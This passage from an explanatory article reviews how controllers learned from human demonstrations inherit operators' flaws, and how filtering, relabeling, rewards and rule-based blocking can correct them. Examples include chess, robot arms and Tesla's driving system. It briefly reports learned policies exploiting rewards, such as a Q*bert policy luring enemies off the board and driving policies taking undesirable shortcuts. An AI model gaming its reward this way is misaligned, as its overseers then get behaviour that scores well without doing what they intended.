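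Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 model failed because stronger players' moves vary less, which leaves fewer scattered errors to remove. They found that moves in common positions did vary less as the rating limit rose. But skill and variety changed together in the chess data, so this comparison cannot show that variety was the cause. They got cleaner evidence from a simple classification task with five simulated experts, where they could directly set how much the experts disagreed. The model beat the best expert when the experts disagreed a lot and the temperature was low.

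The theory also assumes that the training data cover every situation the model will meet. That is harder in long tasks. Sriraman and colleagues showed that slips in such tasks can make flawless runs too rare to learn from.

### Chess models built to repeat human mistakes

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young et al. (2020) wanted a chess program that would play like people at a given level, mistakes included. They trained nine versions of a network called Maia, each on 12 million games from players in one rating band, from 1100 to 1900. Maia picks the move that a player in its band is most likely to make, without searching through possible continuations for the best move as ordinary chess programs do.

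Selected versions of Maia matched 51 to 53 percent of human moves in the rating band they predicted best. Two strong chess programs, Leela and Stockfish, matched at most 46 and 41 percent. Each version of Maia was best at predicting players near the level it was trained on, often those one band higher. For example, the version trained on players rated 1100 to 1199 did best on those rated 1200 to 1299. One possible reason is that choosing the most common move cancels out some individual mistakes, so the predictions resemble the play of slightly better players.

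Maia was also better than Leela at predicting *blunders*, moves that cut a player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then trained a separate network to predict whether a player's next move would be a blunder. In a test set where half the moves were blunders, it was right 68 percent of the time from the board alone, and 72 percent when it was also given details such as the players' ratings and the time on their clocks. For positions that many people had faced, another network predicted with 77 percent accuracy whether more than a tenth of them had blundered.

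Human mistakes in chess are partly predictable from the position, which limits how many of them voting can remove. In some positions, the blunder may even be the most common move. This also explains why Maia and the models in *Transcendence* can seem to give opposite results, even though both favor the most likely move. Maia repeats mistakes that many players at one level would make, while the models in *Transcendence* improve on the players they learned from by leaving out mistakes that few would make.

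We can learn little about stress from either experiment. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg excluded the fastest games and dropped moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, because players in a hurry may move almost at random. This is sensible for a study of skill, but it removes the time pressure that would be most relevant to a tired driver or a crane operator running late.

### Robots that learn from operators of mixed skill

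Mandlekar and colleagues compared what robots learned from good and bad operators. Two of their six operators were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each recorded 50 demonstrations of each task. Less skilled operators took longer to finish. The table gives simulated robots' success rates, in percent, on two tasks: moving a can into a bin and fitting a square nut onto a rod. "With memory" means the network also used earlier observations.

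| Demonstrations used | Can, plain cloning | Can, with memory | Nut, plain cloning | Nut, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 inexperienced | 57 | 92 | 22 | 39 |
| 100 adequate | 72 | 95 | 27 | 45 |
| 100 experienced | 83 | 99 | 59 | 66 |
| 100 experienced, 100 inexperienced | 76 | 100 | 47 | 73 |
| 100 experienced, 100 adequate | 91 | 100 | 57 | 74 |

Robots inherited some of their operators' lack of skill. Adding inexperienced operators' demonstrations to those of experienced operators made plain cloning worse on both tasks, even though it doubled the size of the log. Adding them to adequate operators' demonstrations made little difference. The networks with memory improved in every case, so flawed demonstrations can still contain useful information.

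Memory may help because the robot's recent movements show which technique it is following, so the network doesn't have to blend two techniques. If so, memory could also help a network reproduce one operator's bad technique from start to finish. Even with memory, weak demonstrations didn't work as well as good ones. Trained on 200 demonstrations from a single proficient operator, the network with memory fitted the nut 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the best mixture in the table.

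In another experiment, one operator recorded two attempts from each of 100 starting positions, one that put the can in the bin and one that deliberately failed, with the can ending up outside it. A learner that copied both kinds of attempt in exact proportion would succeed half the time. Plain cloning succeeded 64 percent of the time and the network with memory 70 percent.

The team also tried three reinforcement-learning methods, which learned from the same recordings plus a reward for success that should have helped them tell good throws from bad. Two did worse than plain cloning, at 45 and 6 percent, while one that combined rewards with memory reached 75 percent. Marking failures in a log therefore doesn't guarantee that a learner will avoid them.

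All these success rates are somewhat inflated, because Mandlekar and colleagues tested each network repeatedly during training and reported its best result. When they instead chose the version that best predicted demonstrations held back from training, performance was 10 to 100 percent lower. An engineer with a real robot can't easily test every version and may have to choose this way.

### Why Tesla's cars speed

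Tesla's cars are harder to interpret because outsiders cannot examine the training data. Tesla programmed the rolling-stop feature it recalled in 2022, so that behavior was not copied from human drivers, although it resembles a human habit. Speeding is a better candidate for a copied flaw. Tesla's *Article 39*, a file supporting its request for exemptions from European vehicle rules, describes a network that learns to imitate safe, high-quality human driving. People speed often enough that examples could easily get into the training data, even though Tesla selects the clips.

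Five of the former Tesla labelers whom Reuters interviewed for its May 2026 report said that clips of Full Self-Driving regularly showed speeding, and that engineers and others treated the speeding as a low priority. One said that cars regularly exceeded limits by 20 to 30 mph after Tesla introduced "Mad Max", a more aggressive driving mode. Another described a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone.

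Reuters did not see the clips, and the labelers saw only those Tesla assigned to them, so their accounts cannot show how often the cars speed. They don't establish the cause either, because a rise in speeding after the release of "Mad Max" points to a design choice, while a car doing 60 in a 25 zone might have misread the limit.

The Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be ran its own tests of Tesla's supervised self-driving system in July 2026. The group covered about 400 kilometers in three days, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). Johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) reports that the car broke the limit on 55 percent of the stretches tested in Brussels's 30 km/h zones. It averaged 44 km/h on those stretches, and more where traffic flowed freely. In residential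 zones, it exceeded the 20 km/h limit in 42 percent of the cases examined.

These tests also recorded the speed limit shown on the car's screen, which was often 50 even after the car had recognized a 30 sign. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the screen showed a wrong limit in 90 percent of zones. The group campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, and 400 kilometers is a small sample, but it also reported that the car was generally cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists.

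Tesla has a third explanation, that some of the speeding is deliberate. One of the exemptions it requests would let the system exceed the detected limit in certain cases to suit the surrounding traffic. To support this, Tesla analyzed 708 randomly chosen moments when its European test cars were above the detected limit. In the 680 that remained after it excluded slow traffic, the car was never faster than the fastest nearby vehicle, and in 98 percent of them it was at or below the median speed of nearby vehicles.

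However, Tesla included only moments when another vehicle was traveling in the same direction nearby, so the analysis can't show what the car does on an empty road or how often it speeds overall. A car that matches traffic can also pick up a human habit without having learned it from a log, because it will speed if the cars around it are speeding.

The three explanations make different predictions, which a test could check.

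| Cause of speeding | Empty road, car has the correct limit | Change that should slow the car |
|---|---|---|
| Habit copied from drivers | Still speeds, mainly where drivers usually do | Retraining without the speeding examples |
| Wrong limit | Obeys the limit | Supplying the correct limit |
| Designed to match traffic | Obeys the limit | Removing the faster traffic, or switching the feature off |

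A driving mode designed to let the car exceed the speed limit by some margin would also make it speed on an empty road, so testers would need to repeat the drive in different modes.

The Belgian results fit the second explanation fairly well. If the two percentages cover the same stretches, the car was both speeding and displaying a wrong limit on at least 45 percent of them. Its average of 44 km/h would also be legal if the limit were 50, but a car that had copied drivers who ignore 30 zones might travel at 44 too. On at least 35 percent of the stretches, the car displayed a wrong limit without speeding, so the displayed limit can't be the whole explanation, though bends or slow traffic may have held the car back. Stretches where the screen showed the correct limit would help decide between the explanations, but there were too few of them.

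It is also unclear how closely the car's speed depends on the limit shown on its screen. In an end-to-end system, the network could choose a speed from the camera images while separate software works out the limit to display. Testers could check by having the car drive the same empty stretch of road twice, once with a 30 sign and once with a 50 sign. If the display changed but the speed did not, it would be more likely that the network had copied a habit from human drivers.

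Tesla's European route tests don't resolve this. In "living streets", where pedestrians have priority, Tesla reports 196 passes out of 199. A pass means the safety driver did not need to take over to keep the car safe or legal. A driver who regards 25 km/h in a 20 zone as normal may not intervene, whereas the Belgian group measured speed directly. None of Tesla's test cities were in Belgium.

In the Belgian tests, the car also repeatedly tried to pass cyclists on cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids cars to overtake bicycles. Landymore reports that the supervising driver had to stop it several times. The network may have copied good driving from other roads, most of which allow cars to pass a cyclist with enough room. Tesla says its trained drivers recorded about two million miles of example driving in Europe, and Belgium is not among the eight countries it lists as having the most test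 mileage. If the network did copy good driving from elsewhere, filtering out bad drivers would not help, and it would need examples from cycle streets or a written rule.

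## Whether flawed conduct can be found and removed from a log

Engineers can try to keep a controller from copying its operators' flaws by removing flawed conduct from the log before training. To do that, they have to tell good conduct from bad. Some methods rely on people to judge the runs, while others use little or nothing beyond the log itself.

### Grading and ranking runs

Tesla's labelers watch clips and pick out the good driving, which is laborious. Accurate grading can greatly improve the resulting policy. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026) describes a log of 80 simulated demonstrations in which a robot arm carries a bowl to a plate. In 64 of them, the arm lets go of the bowl too early. A policy trained on all 80 succeeded 3.3 percent of the time, and one trained only on the 16 good demonstrations succeeded 93.3 percent of the time.

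Bedi knew which demonstrations were bad because the fault was programmed in. With human operators, somebody has to watch the runs to find the bad ones. Sagheb and Losey call this time-consuming and subjective in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*. But a grader who knows the traffic code can reject a rolling stop even if every driver in the log made one.

Ranking asks less of the judges, who only have to say which of two runs was better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, turn such rankings into a reward with a method called T-REX. A neural network assigns a reward $\hat r_\theta(s)$ to each state, and the rewards in a run $\tau$ add up to a total $\hat R(\tau)$. The network's estimate of the chance that run $j$ is better than run $i$ is

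$$P(\tau_j \text{ better than } \tau_i)=\frac{e^{\hat R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat R(\tau_i)}+e^{\hat R(\tau_j)}}$$

Training raises this probability for every pair in which run $j$ ranks higher. If the two totals are 3 and 2, the probability is 0.73. If training moves them to 4 and 1, the probability rises to 0.95. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximize the reward, which requires a simulator or a machine that can practice safely.

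The policy can outperform every run in the log because the reward also applies to behavior that no run contains. Suppose all the drivers roll through a stop sign at 3 to 8 miles per hour, and the judges prefer the slower crossings. The network may learn that slower is better, and the policy may then stop completely, which no driver did. If the judges prefer faster crossings, the same method would teach the car to speed up. If every driver crosses at exactly the same speed, the ranking contains no information about speed.

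Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained game-playing programs. T-REX scored higher than the best demonstration in seven games. The table shows scores for four of them and includes, for comparison, a version of behavior cloning that learns from video.

| | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 |
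| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |

Extrapolation can also go wrong, as it did in Hero. In Q*bert, the learned reward predicted the true score poorly, and the policy's score is less impressive than it looks because the policy had learned a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board.

These rankings came from the true scores. When paid workers compared videos instead, the majority was right about only 63 to 88 percent of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

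Brown and colleagues also tried ranking runs by date, assuming that a learner improves with practice. This worked about as well as true rankings on most of their simulated walking tasks, and nobody has to judge the runs. A port could rank a trainee crane operator's lifts this way. But if trainees also learn over time which rules they can get away with breaking, a reward learned from that ranking would be higher for lifts that break them.

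### Estimating skill from disagreement

A log may come with no grades or rankings but still record who was at the controls. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use this to estimate each operator's skill. Their method, ILEED, assumes that operator $i$ acts correctly some of the time and at random otherwise:

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i(s)\,\pi^\ast(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

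Here $\pi^\ast$ is the ideal policy, $|A|$ is the number of possible actions, and $\rho_i(s)$ is the operator's skill in state $s$, from 0 to 1. With four possible actions, one of them right, an operator with a skill of 0.9 chooses correctly 92.5 percent of the time, and one with a skill of 0.2 chooses correctly 40 percent of the time. The program estimates both the ideal policy and the operators' skills by searching for the combination that makes the recorded actions most probable, so operators whose choices look random have less influence on the policy.

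In a simulated obstacle course with ten demonstrators, only one of them competent, ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91, compared with 0.18 for plain cloning. The gains were smaller with human demonstrators. Mandlekar and colleagues recorded operators of mixed skill on the task of fitting a nut onto a rod. Over seven combinations of these operators, ILEED averaged 66.4 percent success, compared with 61.6 percent for cloning with memory. The two methods tied when they used the whole log.

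ILEED can also rank the operators by skill. Beliaev and colleagues divided chess players into five groups by rating but did not give ILEED the ratings. Its skill estimates rose with each higher-rated group, although those for the top two were almost equal.

ILEED works because unskilled operators act inconsistently and differently from the others. It fails when most operators make the same mistake. Suppose nine drivers roll through a stop sign and a tenth stops. ILEED's model has to treat one driver as acting at random if rolling through is correct, and nine if stopping is correct. With two possible actions, the log is 256 times as probable if rolling through is correct, so ILEED would rate the driver who stopped as unskilled. If all ten roll through, there is no disagreement to learn from. Beliaev and colleagues prove that their model fits a log better than cloning does unless all the demonstrators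 have identical policies.

### Detecting errors without labels

Sojib and Begum (2024), in *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, do not use even the operators' names. They recruited 15 people with no robotics experience to steer robot arms by tilting a phone. The dataset contains 1,200 demonstrations of five tasks, including some by an expert.

Their program, BED, trains a policy while deciding how much each demonstration should count. In its basic form, it minimizes

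$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i}\big(\pi_\theta(s)-a\big)^2 \;+\; k\Big(mN-\sum_i w_i\Big)^2$$

where $D_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ demonstrations, $|D_i|$ is its number of state-action pairs, and $w_i$ is its weight, between 0 and 1. The first term is the usual cloning error, which the program can reduce by giving low weights to demonstrations that the policy predicts badly. The second stops it from discarding everything, by penalizing it unless the weights add up to the expected number of good demonstrations. In that term, $m$ is the engineers' guess at the good share and $k$ sets the size of the penalty. At the end, the program rounds each weight and discards the demonstrations that get a zero. The full version also compares the paths that the robot took.

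Sojib and Begum tested BED on logs in which a fifth of the demonstrations were bad. Some of the bad ones were clumsy but successful, some failed, and in others a capable operator deliberately did the wrong thing, such as throwing the can away. The last two columns give the success rates of policies trained on the logs with failed demonstrations, before and after filtering.

| | Clumsy runs missed | Failed runs missed | Deliberate errors missed | Success before | Success after |
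|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 71% | 90% |
| Put a can in a bin | 2 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 59% | 67% |
| Fit a nut on a rod | 3 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 23% | 52% |
| Close a drawer (real robot) | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 3 of 14 | 0% | 100% |
| Put a spoon in a cup (real robot) | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 20% | 100% |

Overall, BED missed 8 percent of the clumsy runs, 14 percent of the failures and 26 percent of the deliberate errors. Of the three, the deliberate errors are the closest to violations, since the operator had the skill to do the task properly. Sojib and Begum explain that an expert's deliberate errors have much in common with correct runs, such as efficient movement.

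The test may overstate how well BED detects errors. For every task except the nut, the first author supplied the good demonstrations and novices supplied the natural errors, so BED may have learned partly to recognize one person's style. On the can task, where the same expert supplied both the good runs and the deliberate errors, BED missed nearly half of the errors, although it caught all the deliberate errors on the lifting task.

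BED also assumes that correct demonstrations are in the majority and resemble each other more than incorrect ones do. These assumptions suit occasional slips, but if most drivers share a habit of not stopping when they should, the incorrect demonstrations are the more common and the more alike. BED would then discard the demonstrations from drivers who stop.

Sagheb and Losey adjust the recorded actions instead of discarding runs. They assume the operator meant to do something close to what was recorded. Their program, Counter-BC, considers every action within a chosen distance $\Delta$ of the recorded one and favors a policy that confidently picks one of them. Suppose a driver steered 3, 4 and 5 degrees on three passes through the same bend. With $\Delta$ set at 1 degree, the program can treat the differences as noise and train the policy to steer 4 degrees.

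Sagheb and Losey had 20 people teach a robot arm to play air hockey for two minutes each, and the people occasionally missed. Robots trained with Counter-BC hit the puck more often than those trained with plain cloning or two other methods for imperfect data. On the can task, Counter-BC's success rate was 21 percent higher, in relative terms, than plain cloning's. But if $\Delta$ is too large, the policy oversimplifies and can do worse than plain cloning. The method also requires all the operators to intend the same thing. It would not correct a rolling stop that every driver makes at 3 miles per hour, because that behavior is already simple and consistent.

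### Newer filters and what they select

Since 2025, researchers have proposed many ways to score robot demonstrations automatically. *Learning from the Best* (2026) uses smoothness as a sign of skill and reports a 16 percent higher success rate on a two-armed task using only 50 of 300 demonstrations. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) ranks demonstrations by the spectral power of their motion, which is supposed to reveal inefficient control.

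*CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several such scores under the same conditions, using demonstrations that all succeeded but came from operators of different skill. The table shows success rates on the nut task, in percent, for policies trained on part of the log. A policy trained on all 300 demonstrations succeeded 79.7 percent of the time.

| Demonstrations kept | 25% | 50% | 75% |
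|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 62.5 | 70.7 | 76.3 |
| Shortest | 63.0 | 76.5 | 80.4 |
| Greatest estimated benefit (CUPID) | 62.8 | 77.2 | 82.0 |
| Most varied paths | 41.7 | 68.5 | 77.0 |

Some filters beat random selection, but none significantly outperformed the full log on any task. The experiment was too small to rule out useful gains. The filter that selected for variety did worst because it kept mostly demonstrations from the least skilled operators. At the 25 percent level, 51 of its 75 demonstrations came from them and two came from the most skilled.

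Xu and colleagues also show that a spectral-power score can measure something much simpler than inefficient control. If a run has $T$ recorded positions $x(t)$, the score they analyzed equals

$$W = T\sum_{t}\lVert x(t)\rVert^2$$

Reordering the positions leaves $W$ unchanged, so it can't distinguish smooth motion from jerky motion. The average squared position varies little within a task, so the score is roughly proportional to $T^2$. On the nut task, it ranked the demonstrations almost exactly by length.

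How long a run takes is a fair guide to skill when every run achieves the same result, but a bad guide to compliance. Suppose a crane operator is required to let the load stop swinging but does so on only 70 of 100 lifts, and the 30 lifts without the wait are the shortest. A filter that keeps the shortest half of the log would keep all 30 of those and only 20 that followed the rule. Violations would rise from 30 to 60 percent of the training data, and a controller that takes the most common action would switch from waiting to not waiting.

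Bedi found a similar problem with length. The faulty runs lasted 500 steps and the good ones about 325, so several scores separated them perfectly. After Bedi cut all the runs to the same length, some of those scores did no better than chance.

Even a score that detects errors accurately may not lead to a better policy. The most accurate of Bedi's scores produced a policy that succeeded 13 percent of the time, while a less accurate one, which compared each run with known good runs, produced a policy that succeeded 90 percent of the time. This gap is puzzling because every filter kept 60 of the 80 demonstrations, and at least 44 of those 60 must have been faulty, however good the filter. Perhaps removing a few of the worst runs was enough to make the network keep the gripper closed instead of opening it. The experiment covered only one task and one fault.

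Other methods try to measure a demonstration's effect on the policy directly. *CUPID* (2025) uses *influence functions*, which estimate how a trained policy would change if one demonstration counted slightly more in training. Engineers run the policy and mark each attempt as a success or a failure. A demonstration scores well if giving it more weight would make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes using the method on a real robot to filter out demonstrations that are low-quality or contain misleading cues. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) instead measures influence on a set of validation examples, and reports that selecting demonstrations this way removes failed ones.

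The estimates can be unstable. When Xu and colleagues scored the same log with three separately trained policies, the rankings correlated only weakly (0.16 to 0.31).

*TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a preference for demonstrations that complement each other, and reports the largest gains of this group. On three real-robot tasks, success rates were 65, 35 and 80 percentage points higher than with unfiltered data. But the method was choosing simulated demonstrations to add to real ones, so much of the benefit may come from removing behavior that works only in the simulator, rather than from removing human flaws.

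A demonstration's influence on success, like Recap's reward, depends on what people count as success. If the car only has to arrive undamaged, demonstrations with rolling stops may score highly.

### Inferring what the operator wanted

An operator's aims may be better than the operator's conduct. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover the reward that a person was pursuing, so that a machine can pursue it more competently. To do this, it needs a model of how people fall short of their aims. A common one, *noisy rationality*, assumes that people usually choose what they value most and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones:

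$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{U(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{U(s,a')}}$$

where $U(s,a)$ is the value to the person of taking action $a$ in state $s$. With two actions, the difference in value is the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. If drivers signal at a junction 70 percent of the time, the model infers that they value signaling by $\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.85$ more than not signaling. That is the right conclusion if the other 30 percent simply forgot.

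The model does badly with errors that most people make. If 90 percent of drivers roll through a stop sign, it assigns rolling a value 2.2 higher than stopping. If they all wanted to stop but mistook a slow roll for a standstill, that estimate has the wrong sign, and a larger log only makes it more certain. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) points out that people's errors are often systematic in this way. Other researchers have built particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, into the model, but they have to know which biases to include.

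### Why the log cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a program cannot work out both a person's aims and their errors from the data without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward $R$, which is what the person wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

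Suppose a driver always rolls through the stop sign at an empty junction. At least four explanations fit.

| What the driver wants | How the driver acts on it |
|---|---|
| To roll through | Does what achieves the aim |
| To stop | Does the opposite of what would achieve the aim |
| Nothing in particular | Rolls through regardless |
| To stop | Tries to, but mistakes a slow roll for a stop |

All four predict the same log. In fact, any reward fits any policy, because there is always a planner that produces that policy regardless of the reward.

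When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The first three explanations are about as short as any can be, because each needs only a description of what the driver does and a few extra instructions. The second just adds two minus signs to the first, one on the reward and one on the planner. So we can't use simplicity to tell a driver who wants to roll through from one who wants to stop and always does the reverse.

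The fourth explanation is a more believable account of a driver who wanted to stop but made a mistake. It is probably longer, because it has to specify how the driver misjudges speed, by how much and in what conditions. A preference for simplicity would then count against it even if it were true. Armstrong and Mindermann support this part of the argument with examples from psychology rather than a proof. The rest of the argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign take little code.

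More driving data would not help, because the argument already assumes the observer knows what the driver would do in every situation. Suppose the driver stops completely only when a police car is nearby. The log would fit a driver who knows how to stop and usually prefers not to, but it would also fit one who misjudges speed except when police are watching. Most people would choose the first explanation because of what they already believe about how people make mistakes.

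### What can break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring people's aims. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share some assumptions, and a program could use them too. A modest assumption, that skilled drivers do not regularly do the opposite of what they want, rules out the second explanation in the table. But assuming that drivers mostly do what they want also favors the first explanation over the fourth, so even a reasonable assumption can lead to the wrong answer.

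Another option is to gather evidence from outside the log, such as people's rankings of runs. Brown and colleagues note that a single pair of runs with different ranks rules out the third explanation, a reward that is zero everywhere. If drivers who roll through stop signs consistently rank full stops higher, that suggests they approve of stopping but fail to do it. Rankings are also human behavior, though, so this works only if people rank according to what they want and can see the difference between the runs.

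Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who matches Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to please him by losing and think he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but the steps in her reasoning differ. An engineer could read those steps in a computer program if its variables mean what their names suggest, but nobody can yet read them in a human driver.

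When a written rule defines correct conduct, a program can search the log for violations. The law requires a full stop at a stop sign whatever drivers want, so the program can look for crossings in which the car's speed never reached zero. This is the most reliable way to find a shared habit, because it works however many operators have the habit. But it works only for rules that the recorded data can test, and removing the violations may leave very few examples to learn from. If only 0.5 percent of drivers stop, as Elluswamy said, 10,000 crossings would yield 50 usable examples. Many of those drivers may have stopped for cross traffic, leaving even fewer examples of stopping at an empty junction.

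A search for violations will also find the justified ones, such as crossing the center line to get around a broken-down truck. A controller trained without those examples might wait behind the truck indefinitely, so somebody has to review such cases or write the exceptions into the rule.

Filters that look for disagreement can find violations without a written rule, but only where most operators comply in situations that look alike to the sensors. In the earlier log of 10,000 decisions, even stressed operators usually followed the rule, so such a filter would work. But if most drivers with a truck close behind them run the amber light, the filter will treat braking as the mistake and remove the records of drivers who braked.

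## What each correction fixes: one example worked through

We can also use the log of 10,000 decisions to compare the benefits and drawbacks of a filter with those of other corrections. Operators broke the rule in 100 of the 500 decisions they made under stress and in 95 of the 9,500 they made when calm. Without correction, a controller that can detect stressful situations and samples actions in the same proportions as the operators will also break the rule about 195 times in 10,000 similar decisions.

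### More data and cleaner data

Recording ten times as much work brings in ten times as many violations, so the controller goes on breaking the rule at the same rate. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, prove a bound that separates what more data can fix from what it can't. If the total reward in a run is at most 1, a clone falls short of the best possible policy by at most about

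$$\frac{(C^\ast-1)H}{2}+\frac{|S|H}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded decisions, $|S|$ is the number of possible states, and $C^\ast$ measures how far the log departs from ideal conduct. It equals 1 for a flawless log. More data shrinks the second term, which reflects imperfect copying. The first term comes from the operators' flaws and stays the same however large $N$ becomes.

Even the copying does not always improve with more data. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained clones on simulated robot-arm demonstrations from a program designed to move like a person. On one task, clones trained on 10,000 runs did better than clones trained on 50,000. On another, training on 10,000 runs worked better than training on 30,000. The differences were small but statistically significant, and they persisted in networks four times larger. Park and Levine have no firm explanation,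 but they suggest that a network that memorizes its examples may stay closer to paths the demonstrator followed.

Filtering does lower the violation rate. Suppose a filter removes 80 of the 100 violations that operators committed under stress. Because stressful situations look unusual, it also discards 160 of the 400 sound decisions they made under stress, but it keeps all the calm records.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
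|---|---|---|
| Sound stressed decisions in the log | 400 | 240 |
| Stressed violations in the log | 100 | 20 |
| Violation rate under stress | 20% | 7.7% |
| Controller's violations per 500 stressed decisions | 100 | 38 |
| Controller's copying errors per 500 stressed decisions | 10 | 19 |

The last row assumes that the controller originally miscopied 2 percent of stressed decisions, and that this error rate rises in inverse proportion to the number of examples. Only 260 of the 500 stressed examples remain, so the rate nearly doubles. On these numbers, the filter prevents about 62 violations and adds about 9 copying errors, which is a good trade unless a copying error does roughly seven times as much harm as a violation. It might, because a hurried driver who runs an amber light usually clears the junction, whereas a controller that starts to brake and then reverses that decision may stop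 in the middle of it.

The assumption of proportional errors may also make the filter look better than it is, because the filter is likely to discard the strangest situations first. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) points out that most frames in a driving log show smooth lane-keeping at nearly constant speed, and that the behaviors most important for safety, such as braking for a car that cuts in, are rare.

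If the controller always takes the most common action, this filter discards sound decisions and prevents no violations, because the controller would have committed none anyway. The filter helps if operators break the rule in 300 of the 500 stressed decisions. With the same hit rates, it would keep 60 of those violations and 120 of the 200 sound decisions. Complying would then be the most common action, and the controller's violations under stress would fall from 500 to none. But only a filter with a written rule or an outside grader could achieve those hit rates.

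### Corrections from a person

Relabeling keeps each situation and replaces only the action, so the dataset loses no examples. If a labeler at a desk breaks the rule as rarely as calm operators do, relabeling the 500 stressed decisions cuts the violations among them from 100 to 5.

However, the log does not show which 500 decisions those are. A company could instead relabel the 2,000 decisions made in heavy traffic, which include 400 of the stressed ones and 96 violations. About 20 violations would remain among them, and 119 in the whole log. At ten seconds per label, this would take about five and a half hours. Relabeling would also remove most of the slips in these decisions, though the labeler would add some.

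A supervisor who takes over from the controller while it runs can correct mistakes that no operator made. These corrections can be collected quickly. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) describes a robot that learned to fold a cardboard box through rounds of takeovers, each of which produced 1 to 1.5 hours of data. Training worked best when it used the whole run but gave the takeovers extra weight.

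But people take over when something is about to go wrong, which is stressful. *ROVE* (2026) describes people in motion-capture suits taking control of a humanoid robot that is close to failing. Even skilled operators hesitate, pull the hand back or spend time getting used to the robot's posture. If supervisors in the example step in at each of the 100 stressed violations, but break the rule themselves as often as stressed operators do, 20 of their 100 corrections will teach the violation again.

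### A reward or a rule from outside the log

Reinforcement learning can push a violation rate toward either extreme. Suppose that breaking the rule saves time worth 5 points, the penalty is 8 points, and the checking program detects half of violations. The average penalty is then 4 points, less than the 5 gained, so training will favor breaking the rule at every opportunity instead of 195 times in 10,000. If the penalty is 12 points, the average is 6, and training will favor never breaking the rule. Elaborate rewards leave more room for such mistakes. *CaRL* (2025), which trains driving policies with a simple reward, warns that rewards with many components need careful tuning and that the policy exploits undesirable shortcuts.

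Engineers can limit the damage by also penalizing departures from the operator's action. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) applied this penalty to a policy cloned from about 20,000 simulated driving images. The policy proposed four actions for each image. For each action, a program projected the car's motion a short time ahead and checked it against three rules from the UK Highway Code. Scores run from −1, when the policy always breaks a rule that applies, to 1, when it always obeys.

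| Rule | Cloned policy | After the best reinforcement method |
|---|---|---|
| Suit speed to conditions | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Keep a safe following distance | 0.75 | about 0.80 |
| Give way to pedestrians and cyclists | −1.00 | 1.00 |

On icy roads, the cloned policy obeyed the speed rule 43.6 percent of the time. Dagda and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrations, which did not always obey it either. Reinforcement learning raised compliance to 100 percent. This result comes closest to showing experimentally that a habit shared by operators can be corrected, although the demonstrator was a program, not a group of people. Following distance barely improved, probably because it depends on what the car in front does next.

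The test favored the policy in some ways. The same checker produced both the reward and the final scores, and the policy only predicted actions for recorded images, so its actions never affected what it saw next. The reward did not include progress, and the best version braked more often than the others. The policy's throttle commands also became much closer to the demonstrator's during the second stage, so some of the gain may have come from better copying.

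A rule that blocks actions needs no retraining. If it blocked every violation in the example, the count would fall from 195 to zero, whatever their causes. If it also wrongly blocked 1 percent of the 9,805 sound decisions, about 98 would be lost.

How the machine responds when the rule blocks it matters a great deal. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) cloned policies for a robot arm that sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand, and put a fork into a model of a mouth. Without a safety filter, the policies broke the limits on contact 56 percent of the time, and every run contained a violation. Their filter slows or stops the robot along the path it had already chosen. With it, violations fell to zero, and the average success rate was 80 percent, compared with 79 percent without it.

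On the sorting task they also tried a common alternative, which steers the robot away from danger. It succeeded 43 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for braking along the path. In simulation, the alternative averaged 4 percent. It pushed the arm off its path into positions that the demonstrations did not cover, and the clone often could not recover.

### The corrections side by side

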